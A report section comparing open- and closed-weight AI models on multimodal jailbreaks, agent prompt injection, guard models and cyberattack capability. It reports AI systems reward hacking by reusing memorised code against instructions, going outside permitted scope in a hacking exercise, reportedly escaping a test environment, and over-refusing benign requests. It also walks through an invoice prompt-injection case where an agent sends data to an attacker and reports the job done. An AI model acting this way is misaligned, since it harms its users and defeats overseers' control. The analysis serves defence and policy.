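Pan and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They rewrote each of 972 harmful requests in 24 forms, using text, generated pictures, video, pictures of words, and synthetic speech. They tested seven open models and four closed ones. The closed models were all from Google's Gemini family because only Google's API accepted sound, pictures and text together. A model that doesn't understand a request can look safe by accident, so they counted only requests the model had understood. The table shows the percentage of understood requests that got a harmful answer, for six of the models.

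| Model | One kind of input | Text plus a picture, video or sound | Text, sound, and a picture or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni (open) | 11 | 21 | 24 |
| VITA-1.5 (open) | 5 | 37 | 37 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 (open) | 18 | 47 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 7 | 20 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 6 | 26 | 37 |

Adding image and audio inputs made both open and closed models less safe. A closed model got the best results, but Qwen3-Omni did better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on combined inputs. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen and competes with Google, so the company has an interest in that comparison.

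Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, found almost no such gap. They sent 200 harmful requests to six models as text and as images, and to the four that accept sound as speech too. These are the percentages refused:

| Model | Text | Image | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni (open) | 97 | 97 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (open) | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | 92 | 96 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 92 | 94 | 93 |
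| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 93 | 96 | – |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 96 | 71 | – |

GPT-4o's 71% looks worse than it is, because unusable replies didn't count as refusals and none of its valid answers fully complied.

The studies probably disagree because they changed different things. Wang and colleagues kept each request's wording and changed only its format, presenting it as a picture of the text or an audio recording. Pan and colleagues often moved the harmful part of the request into a generated scene and referred to it in typed text. Current models seem fairly good at recognising a familiar harmful sentence in any form, but much worse at recognising a harmful request that contains no such sentence.

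Weaker models can give harmful answers more often when harmful instructions appear in an image instead of text. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 100 samples, using a written safety reminder that a deployer might add to every prompt. When the harmful instructions moved from text into an image, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 51.5% in LLaVA-CoT, from 2.0% to 21.0% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL, and from 25.3% to 39.2% in R1-OneVision.

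Audio models differ in whether speech or text input leads to more toxic responses. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi4 tended to give more toxic responses to speech than to text, while Alibaba's Qwen2 did the opposite. The differences were small.

Findings from open models can sometimes be turned against closed ones, so weaknesses like these may matter beyond the models that researchers tested.

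### A harmless picture and a harmless sentence

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a rooftop with the message "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Separate image and text filters would treat both as ordinary, but together they suggest that someone may be thinking about suicide. A blocklist can't solve this, because almost any picture can become worrying when paired with certain sentences.

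The researchers, who work at Apple, had people label 8,187 pairs of real images and short texts, and asked 17 open and closed models to classify them as safe, borderline or unsafe. The models were right about 90% of the time when the picture and text were both plainly unsafe. When each was harmless alone but the pair was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. In 34% of the errors on pairs that needed joint reasoning, the model had classified the picture and the text correctly on their own. (Apple develops its own models and competes with several of the companies whose models it tested.)

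Models often misjudge safety even when they recognize what an image shows, so better image recognition wouldn't fix most of their safety errors. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), three models correctly answered a question about what was visible in 48 to 51 of 60 pairs of images, but gave the right safety verdict on only 15 to 28 pairs. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with images and captions. Models understood each part but failed to connect them.

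Making a model stricter about unsafe requests can also make it refuse more borderline ones, such as educational questions about a sensitive subject. When Palaskar and colleagues changed the instructions given to Gemini 1.5 to reduce refusals of borderline requests, those refusals fell from 62.4% to 10.4%, but refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%.

### Inkling's multimodal test

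Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines tested it on harmful prompts paired with benign ones that look similar but deserve an answer. The tests covered 17 languages and used text, image and audio inputs. Palaskar and colleagues describe a pair of this kind, in which the same page from a chemistry textbook appears once with the question "what could we create with these mixtures?" and once with a question about making poison.

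The benign half of each pair measures over-refusal, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The company's model card illustrates the trade-off with results from FORTRESS, a public test that scores harmful and benign requests separately. Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% on the harmful requests but 55.1% on the benign ones, while Inkling scored 78.0% and 95.9%.

Thinking Machines published no scores from its own multimodal test, saying only that the results were "in line with other open-weight models". If so, Inkling was not notably worse than the open models the company chose for comparison, which supports its argument that the release added little risk. It doesn't establish that Inkling refuses harmful requests well, because open models differ so much. On the harmful half of FORTRESS, the other open models in the card scored from 36.0% to 77.6%. In Pan and colleagues' test, the rate of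 harmful answers to the most complex inputs ranged from 24% to 65% among open models.

A summary of this kind can also hide poor results for one type of input or one language. Thinking Machines Lab says it paid attention to whether Inkling behaved consistently across text, audio and images, but gives no separate figures for them. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages to test 11 open models. The models did worse in widely used languages such as English when the harm was mainly in the image, and in languages with less training data when it was mainly in the text. Newer and larger Qwen models were safer overall, but improved most in the widely used languages. The benchmark has no audio.

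The design of the pairs also matters. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) examined a test that pairs each photograph with both a benign and a harmful prompt. A classifier given a blank grey image instead of the photograph still told the two apart almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. It could do this from the wording alone, so the test measured little about images. Thinking Machines has not said how it avoided this problem.

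### Faces, voices, places and documents

Some requests are impossible or impractical without a picture or recording. Someone might ask a model to name a stranger from a photograph, recognise a speaker by voice, or work out where a photograph was taken from shop signs and plants. They might also ask it to extract names, birth dates and diagnoses from a thousand scanned letters. People could already do these things without a model, but a model makes them quick and inexpensive to repeat.

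When someone asks a model to identify a person or extract personal details from an image, the content is rarely harmful in itself. A blind person may want to know which relative is in a family photograph, and a hospital may need the details from its own letters, but a stalker or a thief could send an identical request. These cases differ in whether the people concerned agreed, which neither the image nor the wording of the request reliably shows.

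*Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon et al., 2026) tested similar requests, though not face or voice recognition specifically. It paired short first-person videos, like those from smart glasses, with 2,902 harmful spoken requests. Among the models that answered in text, Google's open Gemma 4 E4B responded unsafely to 54.3% of requests and its closed Gemini 3 Flash to 57.7%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which the researchers classed as closed, responded unsafely to 15.9%. Privacy was one of the two categories in which models generally did worst. When asked for help secretly recording someone, Gemini identified the harm to that person's privacy but still suggested where to hide the camera. Muse Spark refused and suggested asking for consent.

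The sound of a voice could also reveal that a user needs more protection, but a model may not act on it. Han and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B the same requests in synthetic voices of different apparent ages and sexes. The model was not measurably more careful when the voice sounded like a child's.

Blunt rules against discussing people in photographs can treat groups unequally. In *VISTA* (2026), a study of how models describe people, the open model Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people. The closed GPT-4o-mini refused for at most 1.6% of any group, so closed models aren't always more restrictive. These figures are for describing people rather than naming them.

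A closed service can use its usual controls to limit attempts to identify people, for instance by scanning uploads or suspending an account that submits hundreds of strangers' faces. *UniSAFE* (2026), a test of models that both read and produce images, reports that in the commercial models, the system blocked some requests and the model itself declined others. None of the open models tested showed any sign of a working filter.

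Someone with a downloaded model can fine-tune it on labelled photographs of particular people, or connect it to a private collection of such photographs, without any provider noticing.

### Keeping images and recordings private

The same lack of oversight protects honest users' privacy. A recording of a medical appointment contains the patient's voice as well as the words, and may pick up relatives or other patients who never agreed to share anything. If a hospital transcribes it with an open model on its own machines, none of this reaches another company.

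The hospital loses that benefit if it uses an open model through someone else's API, because the host receives the recording. Inkling needs data-centre hardware, so many organisations would have to choose a smaller model to keep everything in-house. The similar results for Gemma 4 E4B and Gemini 3 Flash suggest that a smaller model isn't necessarily worse at refusing harmful requests. But it may refuse more harmless ones. With a blank image attached, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 67% of the harmless but risky-sounding requests in Zhang and colleagues' test.

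### Which guard models can screen images and audio?

A deployer can add a guard model to make up for weak refusals, but many guard models don't cover every type of input. Thinking Machines Lab suggests Llama Guard for Inkling, and the earliest versions of Llama Guard handle only text. Inkling's model card doesn't specify which version to use or how to screen images and audio.

Researchers have built guard models with wider coverage:

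| Guard model | What it screens | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | Text, images, video and audio | Its tests paired text with one other input, never pictures with sound |
| GuardTrace-VL | Questions with images, plus the model's reasoning and answer | Audio |
| MiShield | Several images together | Text and audio |

*OmniGuard* (2025), which has versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, comes closest to covering the inputs Inkling accepts. But its tests did not combine sound with pictures or video, and Pan and colleagues found that 7 of their 11 models were most vulnerable to that combination. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) can catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking question because it checks the model's output as well as the user's input.

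MiShield, from *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026), is designed to detect images that are harmless separately but harmful as a set. It was 91% accurate on its developers' test, with similar results for safe and unsafe sets. At that rate, a hospital screening 10,000 harmless sets would get roughly 900 false alarms. Some of its errors came from inferring a harmful story from harmless images.

Even a guard model that reads images and text together may miss what a request refers to. If a user sends a photograph of fruit and a bottle of pills and asks "how much of this can I give a toddler?", the meaning of the question depends on whether "this" is the fruit or the pills. *COMIC* (2026) argues that most existing guards judge the picture and text as a whole, and proposes checking which object the user means before the model answers.

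A deployer who lacks a suitable guard model can transcribe speech, extract any words from images, and run the results through a text filter. The filter should catch harmful sentences that are spoken or photographed, and might catch instructions planted in an image to make an agent act. It will miss anything that depends on the scene, the speaker's tone or background sounds.

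## What does tool use change?

When a language model only writes text, someone has to read and act on that text before it does any harm. A model with tools can act before anyone reads its output. If a chat model wrongly tells a hospital clerk to pay a forged invoice, the clerk may spot the forgery. If an agent can make payments, the money may be gone before the clerk sees the invoice. Tools also give a model information it never learned, including material its developer filtered out of the training data.

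How often a model refuses harmful requests in conversation is a poor guide to what it will do as an agent. The American company Reflection measured both for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes its first open-weight model, Beam. In the agent test, another language model played a user who began with a legitimate task and then pushed towards a harmful goal, such as fraud, for up to 15 turns. In conversation, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worse than Beam in all 15 categories of harm. As agents, though, Beam went along with the harmful goal 14.5% of the time and DeepSeek's model only 4.4%. Inkling went along 37.0% of the time, although it never did so in a simpler test that asked only for the next step of a task. Reflection competes with the developers of both other models, but its agent test favoured DeepSeek's model over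 its own.

EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), a blog essay, argues that most of an agent's risk comes from the system around the model. Its rough formula multiplies six factors (reasoning, tools, authority, connectivity, persistence and scale) and divides by three kinds of control (containment, monitoring and policy enforcement). Of the six factors, the weights supply only reasoning. Nobody could put real numbers into this formula, and it leaves out a model's tendency to misbehave, which also comes partly from the weights. But the same weights are clearly more dangerous with access to a bank account than without it.

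### Permissions, isolation, logs and approval

Suppose a hospital's accounts department sets up an assistant that reads incoming invoices, records the amounts and emails suppliers. Four kinds of control outside the model can limit the damage if the assistant goes wrong.

Permissions determine which tools and data the assistant can use. It might be able to open the invoice folder but not patient records, and to email only suppliers on an approved list. Ordinary software checks each request, so the limits apply whatever the model writes.

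Isolation limits what a running program can reach. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, ran each agent in a container, a sealed-off environment on a larger machine. The agent could not change the container's core files and had only restricted network access. Isolation is good protection for an agent that runs code, but less so for the invoice assistant, which has to send email to the outside world.

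Logs record what the agent read, wrote and ran. They help people reconstruct an incident, but they can prevent one only if a person or program checks them in time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that these records are usually too long and complex for a user to inspect effectively.

Human approval means that the software pauses before certain actions until a person agrees. Beam, for example, runs a vending business in the cafeteria of Reflection's New York office. Andon Labs, which oversees the experiment, caps Beam's spending and requires a person to approve bank transfers. The team also counts the actions Beam attempts, because a blocked transfer does no damage but is still evidence of how the model behaves. Approval depends on people paying attention, and a clerk who approves 200 routine emails a day will probably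 stop reading them.

The main difference between a closed agent product and an open model is who has to set these controls up:

| Control | Closed agent product | Open model that a deployer assembles |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The developer builds the settings; the customer chooses what to connect | The deployer chooses or writes them |
| Isolation | The developer, if the agent runs on its servers; otherwise shared with the customer | The deployer |
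| Logs | The developer keeps its own and usually shows the customer some of them | The deployer keeps the only ones |
| Human approval | The developer builds the pauses; the customer can often relax them | The deployer decides where to pause and who approves |

eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* adds monitoring, testing and policy enforcement to the list of jobs that fall to an organisation running the model itself, which are only part of a deployer's wider duties. The deployer doesn't have to start from nothing, since developers such as Moonshot AI and Reflection offer agent software to go with their models.

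A company that builds its own agent on a closed model's API is in much the same position. The provider still screens and monitors requests, but the company decides whether the agent can read patient records. For permissions and approval, whether the company uses a finished product or a component therefore matters more than whether the weights are closed or open.

### A planted instruction in an invoice

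The hospital receives a scanned invoice. A clerk asks the assistant to record the amount due and email the supplier a confirmation. But someone has added small print to the scan telling the reader to send the hospital's recent invoices to another address.

The model processes the small print together with the clerk's request. Formatting marks which text came from the clerk, but the model respects that distinction only because it was trained to, and it can make mistakes. The attack, known as prompt injection or agent hijacking, succeeds if the model treats the small print as part of the job. The model then makes two requests to the email tool, one for the confirmation and one for the theft, and tells the clerk that the invoice is done.

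The clerk may never find out. Dziemian and colleagues describe a similar case in which a marketing email gets an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

An approved list of recipients would block the second email even if the model had followed the planted instruction. Human approval would work if the clerk noticed the unfamiliar address. A guard model trained to spot dangerous content might well let the email through, because accounts departments routinely send invoices. No single control covers everything. If the small print contained an instruction to record a different bank account for the supplier, the assistant could follow it without emailing anyone.

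The same instruction could arrive as speech in a voicemail, which a text filter can't check without a transcript.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks that plant instructions in documents that models use to write compliance paperwork. The attacks worked 84% to 90% of the time on three small open models, 56% on GPT-4o and 11% on Claude Sonnet 5. The comparison is uneven because the open models have only about 7 or 8 billion parameters and are much older than Claude Sonnet 5. Four types of attack each succeeded against Claude at most 5% of the time, so at least one other type must have worked much more often to bring the average up to 11%.

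### How small risks add up

Even a low success rate becomes a problem when an agent reads many hostile documents. If each one has the same chance *p* of hijacking the agent, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* documents succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 200 hostile documents and a 1% success rate for each, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Halving the success rate to 0.5% lowers that chance only to 63%. To keep it below 5%, the hospital would need a success rate of about one in 3,900 per document.

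The 200 documents are only the hostile ones, and a small hospital might take years to receive that many. The outcomes may not be independent. If an attacker sends 200 copies of the same invoice, nearly all may fail or nearly all may succeed. The chance of at least one success is then lower than 87%, but a success would probably mean many thefts instead of one. Attackers can also learn from failures and change the next invoice, in which case the calculation understates the risk.

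### How well do open and closed models resist?

CAISI based its early hijacking tests on AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel, chat and banking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that DeepSeek's open models were more vulnerable than the leading American ones in an evaluation CAISI published in September 2025. Attackers could more easily trick the DeepSeek models into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details.

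By July 2026 the best open models had become harder to hijack. CAISI planted instructions in simulated emails, calendar events and documents, and chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept adapting its attacks to the model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task. As in CAISI's refusal tests, only the closed models had extra safeguards switched on.

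Dziemian and colleagues drew on a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing. Some attempts succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of those on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of those on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. Open-weight models were generally easier to hijack than the Claude and GPT families. The paper's co-authors include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which all had models in the competition.

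In eight of the scenarios, agents operated a computer from screenshots. Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially badly in these, at 16.2%, compared with 8.9% with ordinary tools. Three of the open models couldn't be tested on these scenarios because they don't accept images, which also makes them immune to instructions hidden in a picture.

Attackers can practise on an open model without being watched, but the vulnerable models were a poor place to prepare attacks on the most resistant one, Claude Opus 4.5. When the team replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on the open Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude, while those that had worked on Claude worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Some attacks that had worked on the vulnerable models did work on other closed models.

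Other tests show little consistent difference between open and closed models. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models, and attack success rates averaged 20% for the seven open ones and 19% for the 12 closed ones. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) used attacks that alter the user's task instead of replacing it, and its results for the two groups also overlap. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the models had no added defences. Rates from different rows aren't comparable, because the attacks differed.

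| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Kimi K2: 4.8% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 10.4% to 29.9% | 3.2% to 41.9% |
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | GLM-5: 12.9%; Kimi K2.5: 17.4%; DeepSeek V3.1: 23.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 11.1%; Claude Sonnet 4: 20.6% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 0% to 43.4% | – |

The 3.2% figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading it as resistance because many of the model's runs hit a spending limit and stopped early.

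The widest range of results among open models comes from Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*. Reflection ran 11 open-weight models in the same agent software and attacked each one 949 times with the same message. The attack never succeeded against Kimi K3 and succeeded 0.1% of the time against GLM-5.3. The rate was 3.1% for Beam, 32.5% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 43.4% for Inkling. Reflection competes with the other developers, though again its own model did not perform best. The message is the standard one from AgentDojo, so some developers may have trained their models to ignore it.

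Resisting a hijacking and refusing a harmful request are different skills, which may explain why GLM-5.3 did well here even though it readily carried out offensive cyber work in other tests. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the user wants something harmful, whereas resisting a hijacking means recognising that an instruction didn't come from the user, even if the action, such as sending a few invoices, would otherwise be fine. GLM-5.3 seems to be good at ignoring instructions from outsiders but too willing to help its user, which is better for a hospital using the model than for the people a malicious user might target.

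### What the surrounding software can do about hijacking

Reflection also tested a short policy in its agent software that told the model to treat tool results as data and take instructions only from the user. With the policy, Inkling's hijacking rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1%, and the model completed just as many ordinary tasks. On a second set of tasks, the rate fell from 45.4% to 4.6%. If two deployers used the same Inkling weights, but only one added such a policy, the other would have a far less safe product.

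Nguyen and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect on tasks they chose because agents were especially vulnerable on them. Explicit warnings against planted instructions reduced successful attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. Adding Llama Guard, the guard model suggested for Inkling, reduced them only to 44.0%. Llama Guard mainly checks for harmful conversation, which an instruction planted in a file may not resemble.

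These defences can also make a model less useful, and they work better against some attacks than others. The warnings made one open model, Gemma-3-12B, complete 16.9 percentage points fewer of its ordinary tasks. Marking outside text so that the model can recognise it helped a lot in *INFUSE*, but a defence of this kind barely helped in *Beyond Instruction Override*, where DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell only from 23.2% to 22.1%. The attacks there modify the task the user already set, so they probably look less like outside commands.

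The choice of agent program seems to affect how often attacks succeed, even without an added defence. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in a simple agent program and repeated them, with the same models and tasks, in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Only 102 (22%) worked again. Some of that drop may be luck, since Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often fail when repeated on the same model. Still, the result suggests that the hijacking rate in one program is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

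A low rate against a fixed attack can also be falsely reassuring. Reflection's policy reduced Beam's rate in the first test to 0.3%. Reflection also hired Gray Swan to test Beam with an automated attacker that could keep trying new approaches. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios the attacker could find at least one that worked if it kept searching.

### Irregular's test of GLM-5.3

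Prompt injection makes an agent act against its user. An agent can also cause harm by doing what its user asks, or by breaking the user's rules to complete a task. Irregular's October 2026 study of GLM-5.3 covered the last two risks.

In the 13 attack scenarios, GLM-5.3 had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. Pogorelec reports that it coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own scripts. It completed three scenarios "at least once", but this doesn't show how reliable it was, because a model that succeeds once in ten attempts would be counted the same as one that always succeeds.

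The result was still a clear advance for open models. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 had completed none of the scenarios in this series, mainly because it couldn't sustain long chains of dependent steps. Closed models remain ahead. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

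In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly output memorised code despite being instructed not to. Irregular calls this reward hacking, meaning that a model gets a high score by breaking the rules. In another test, which did not have this rule, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also rely on memorised code.

Beam similarly broke rules in one of Gray Swan's tests, a hacking exercise that limited which systems it could touch. It stayed within those limits in all five attempts when it could solve the exercise that way, but went outside them in four out of five attempts when it couldn't. These are tiny samples, but together with Irregular's finding they suggest that written rules work best when they don't stop the model from finishing its task. A policy against planted instructions helps the model do what the user asked, but a rule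 against opening patient records might prevent it from doing so, so the hospital should enforce that rule through permissions.

Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access. The advice seems sound, although Irregular sells this kind of testing and developers including Reflection have used it.

### Is openness to blame when an agent fails?

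Unruly agents like those in Irregular's study aren't limited to open models, and keeping weights private doesn't guarantee that an agent stays contained. In July 2026, OpenAI's closed models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026).

AsiaOne notes that agents escaped their operators at American companies, but that there was no evidence of agents running on Chinese models doing so. This does not prove that open models are safer, because the American models are generally more capable, and a company running a downloaded model might not notice an escape or might not report it.

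Blaming openness for a failure requires showing that it wouldn't have happened if the developer had kept the same weights private. That is plausible when an attacker uses a downloaded model because a hosted service has banned them. It is much less plausible for the invoice assistant, which could be misled by the same small print whether it ran on Z.ai's servers or the hospital's. GLM-5.3's disregard of instructions also comes from its training, not from its availability for download.

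Openness matters more for what happens next, because only a closed provider can update its defences for every customer at once. The developer of an open model can't observe or revoke a copy that a hospital runs itself, but the hospital can log everything the copy does and switch it off. EHO Musings therefore goes too far in saying that open models have no observability and that nobody can revoke them.

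In a statement that EHO Musings quotes, OpenAI says its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. But if the figure is even roughly right, naming the model explains little about why an agent failed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers report the task, the agent software and the resource limits along with the model's name. Investigators of real incidents would need the same details, plus a list of the agent's permissions.

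## How much risk do open models add?

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing an open model adds to what existing models and other means already allow. It is a more useful guide to the harm a release would cause than a list of harmful things people could do with the model, because they could do some of those things without it. For example, criminals were breaking into hospital networks long before anyone could download a language model, and they can also try to misuse closed models.

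### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of one kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how far people already manage this misuse without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
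4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, including by using open models themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper.

The answer to step 4 depends on what the open model is compared with. A model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. Compared with an equally capable closed model, an open model adds the risk that the closed provider's safeguards would have prevented, so weak safeguards on the closed model make the open one look safer. An open model also adds less risk if an equally capable one is already free to download, even if both are dangerous.

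Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Only the studies of voice-cloning scams and of sexual abuse imagery of children addressed every step at least in part. The threats in the other five may still be real, but those studies hadn't established that open models made them worse. (The team included people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models and gain if people judge the risks to be low.)

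The framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the risk with the benefits of release. It also can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of yet.

### Cyberattacks without open models

A criminal group might look for a flaw in software that a hospital uses, then build an attack on it. Kapoor and colleagues analyzed the first step, the automated search for flaws. They treat writing malware as a separate threat that needs its own analysis, and complain that researchers often lump the two together.

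The existing risk is high. Attackers have long had free toolkits such as Metasploit, as well as fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. They also need only one flaw that works, while a hospital has to worry about all of them. Many attackers don't need a new flaw. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a newsletter post for security staff, Sanabria (2026) observes that opportunistic criminals still make money from flaws several years old, and sees no increase so far in the use of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. For these criminals, a model that finds new flaws adds little. A model that could run the whole attack would be more attractive, and Sanabria expects criminals to adopt one quickly if it works.

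The hospital already installs regular updates and uses layers of protection so that one flaw doesn't open the whole network. Software companies also scan their own code and pay outsiders who report flaws.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated this search with an open model, and judged the marginal risk low. But the open models of the time, such as Llama 2, were far weaker than those of 2026, so the evidence for step 4 needs another look.

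### How far behind are open models on cyberattacks?

One way to measure the risk open models add is the capability lag, the time between the release of a closed model with a given ability and the release of the first open model that matches it. In July 2026, AISI used two kinds of test to estimate this lag for cyberattacks.

The first consisted of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what a compiled program does. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 typically needed more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

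The other test used simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the strongest closed model even when new. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

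The open models were also cheaper to run:

| Open model | Cost per narrow task | Closed model's cost on the same tasks | Cost per network run | Closed models' cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $46 | $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $1.19 | $85 |

An attacker could make about 70 attempts on a network with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, but the DeepSeek attempts tended to stall earlier, so the price advantage is smaller than it appears. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, and all the figures use advertised prices, which may differ from what AISI or an attacker would pay.

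AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it had fewer networks to test on. When a model stalled, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or had lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded.

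By late July, Kimi K3 had not matched the best American models. In a 32-step network attack, those models reached step 28.5 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3, according to UK AISI / CAISI.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better, as AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December. AISI used three new networks with stronger security. On one, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. A difference of one attempt is too small to show which model is better. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, puts the cost of each successful attack at about $42. If failed attempts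 cost the same and three in ten attempts succeed, an attacker would spend about $140 per success.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, a lag of about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the ability of open models has risen. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, notes that Mythos 5 was tested with its safeguards off, a form the public never had, while Kimi was tested as released and refused nothing. The five-month lag therefore understates the change for most attackers, because Kimi's release gave those whom Anthropic would have blocked an ability they didn't have before.

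### Other estimates of the lag

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM-5.3 using an index from the research institute Epoch AI that combines several cyber tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, based on 291 tasks.

Other estimates measure general ability, and Epoch AI has its own index for this. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and benefits from their popularity, published a range in its Fall 2026 report, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public.

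| Source | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| The Decoder | Cyber | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| 凤凰网, on Hugging Face's report | General | The leading models | 2 to 5 months |
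| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

Open models seem to be further behind closed models on cyberattacks than on general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on Raschka's general measure and about five months behind on AISI's cyber test, and Epoch's two indexes show the same pattern. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests this is because open models know about as much about security as closed ones but are less reliable over long operations with many setbacks.

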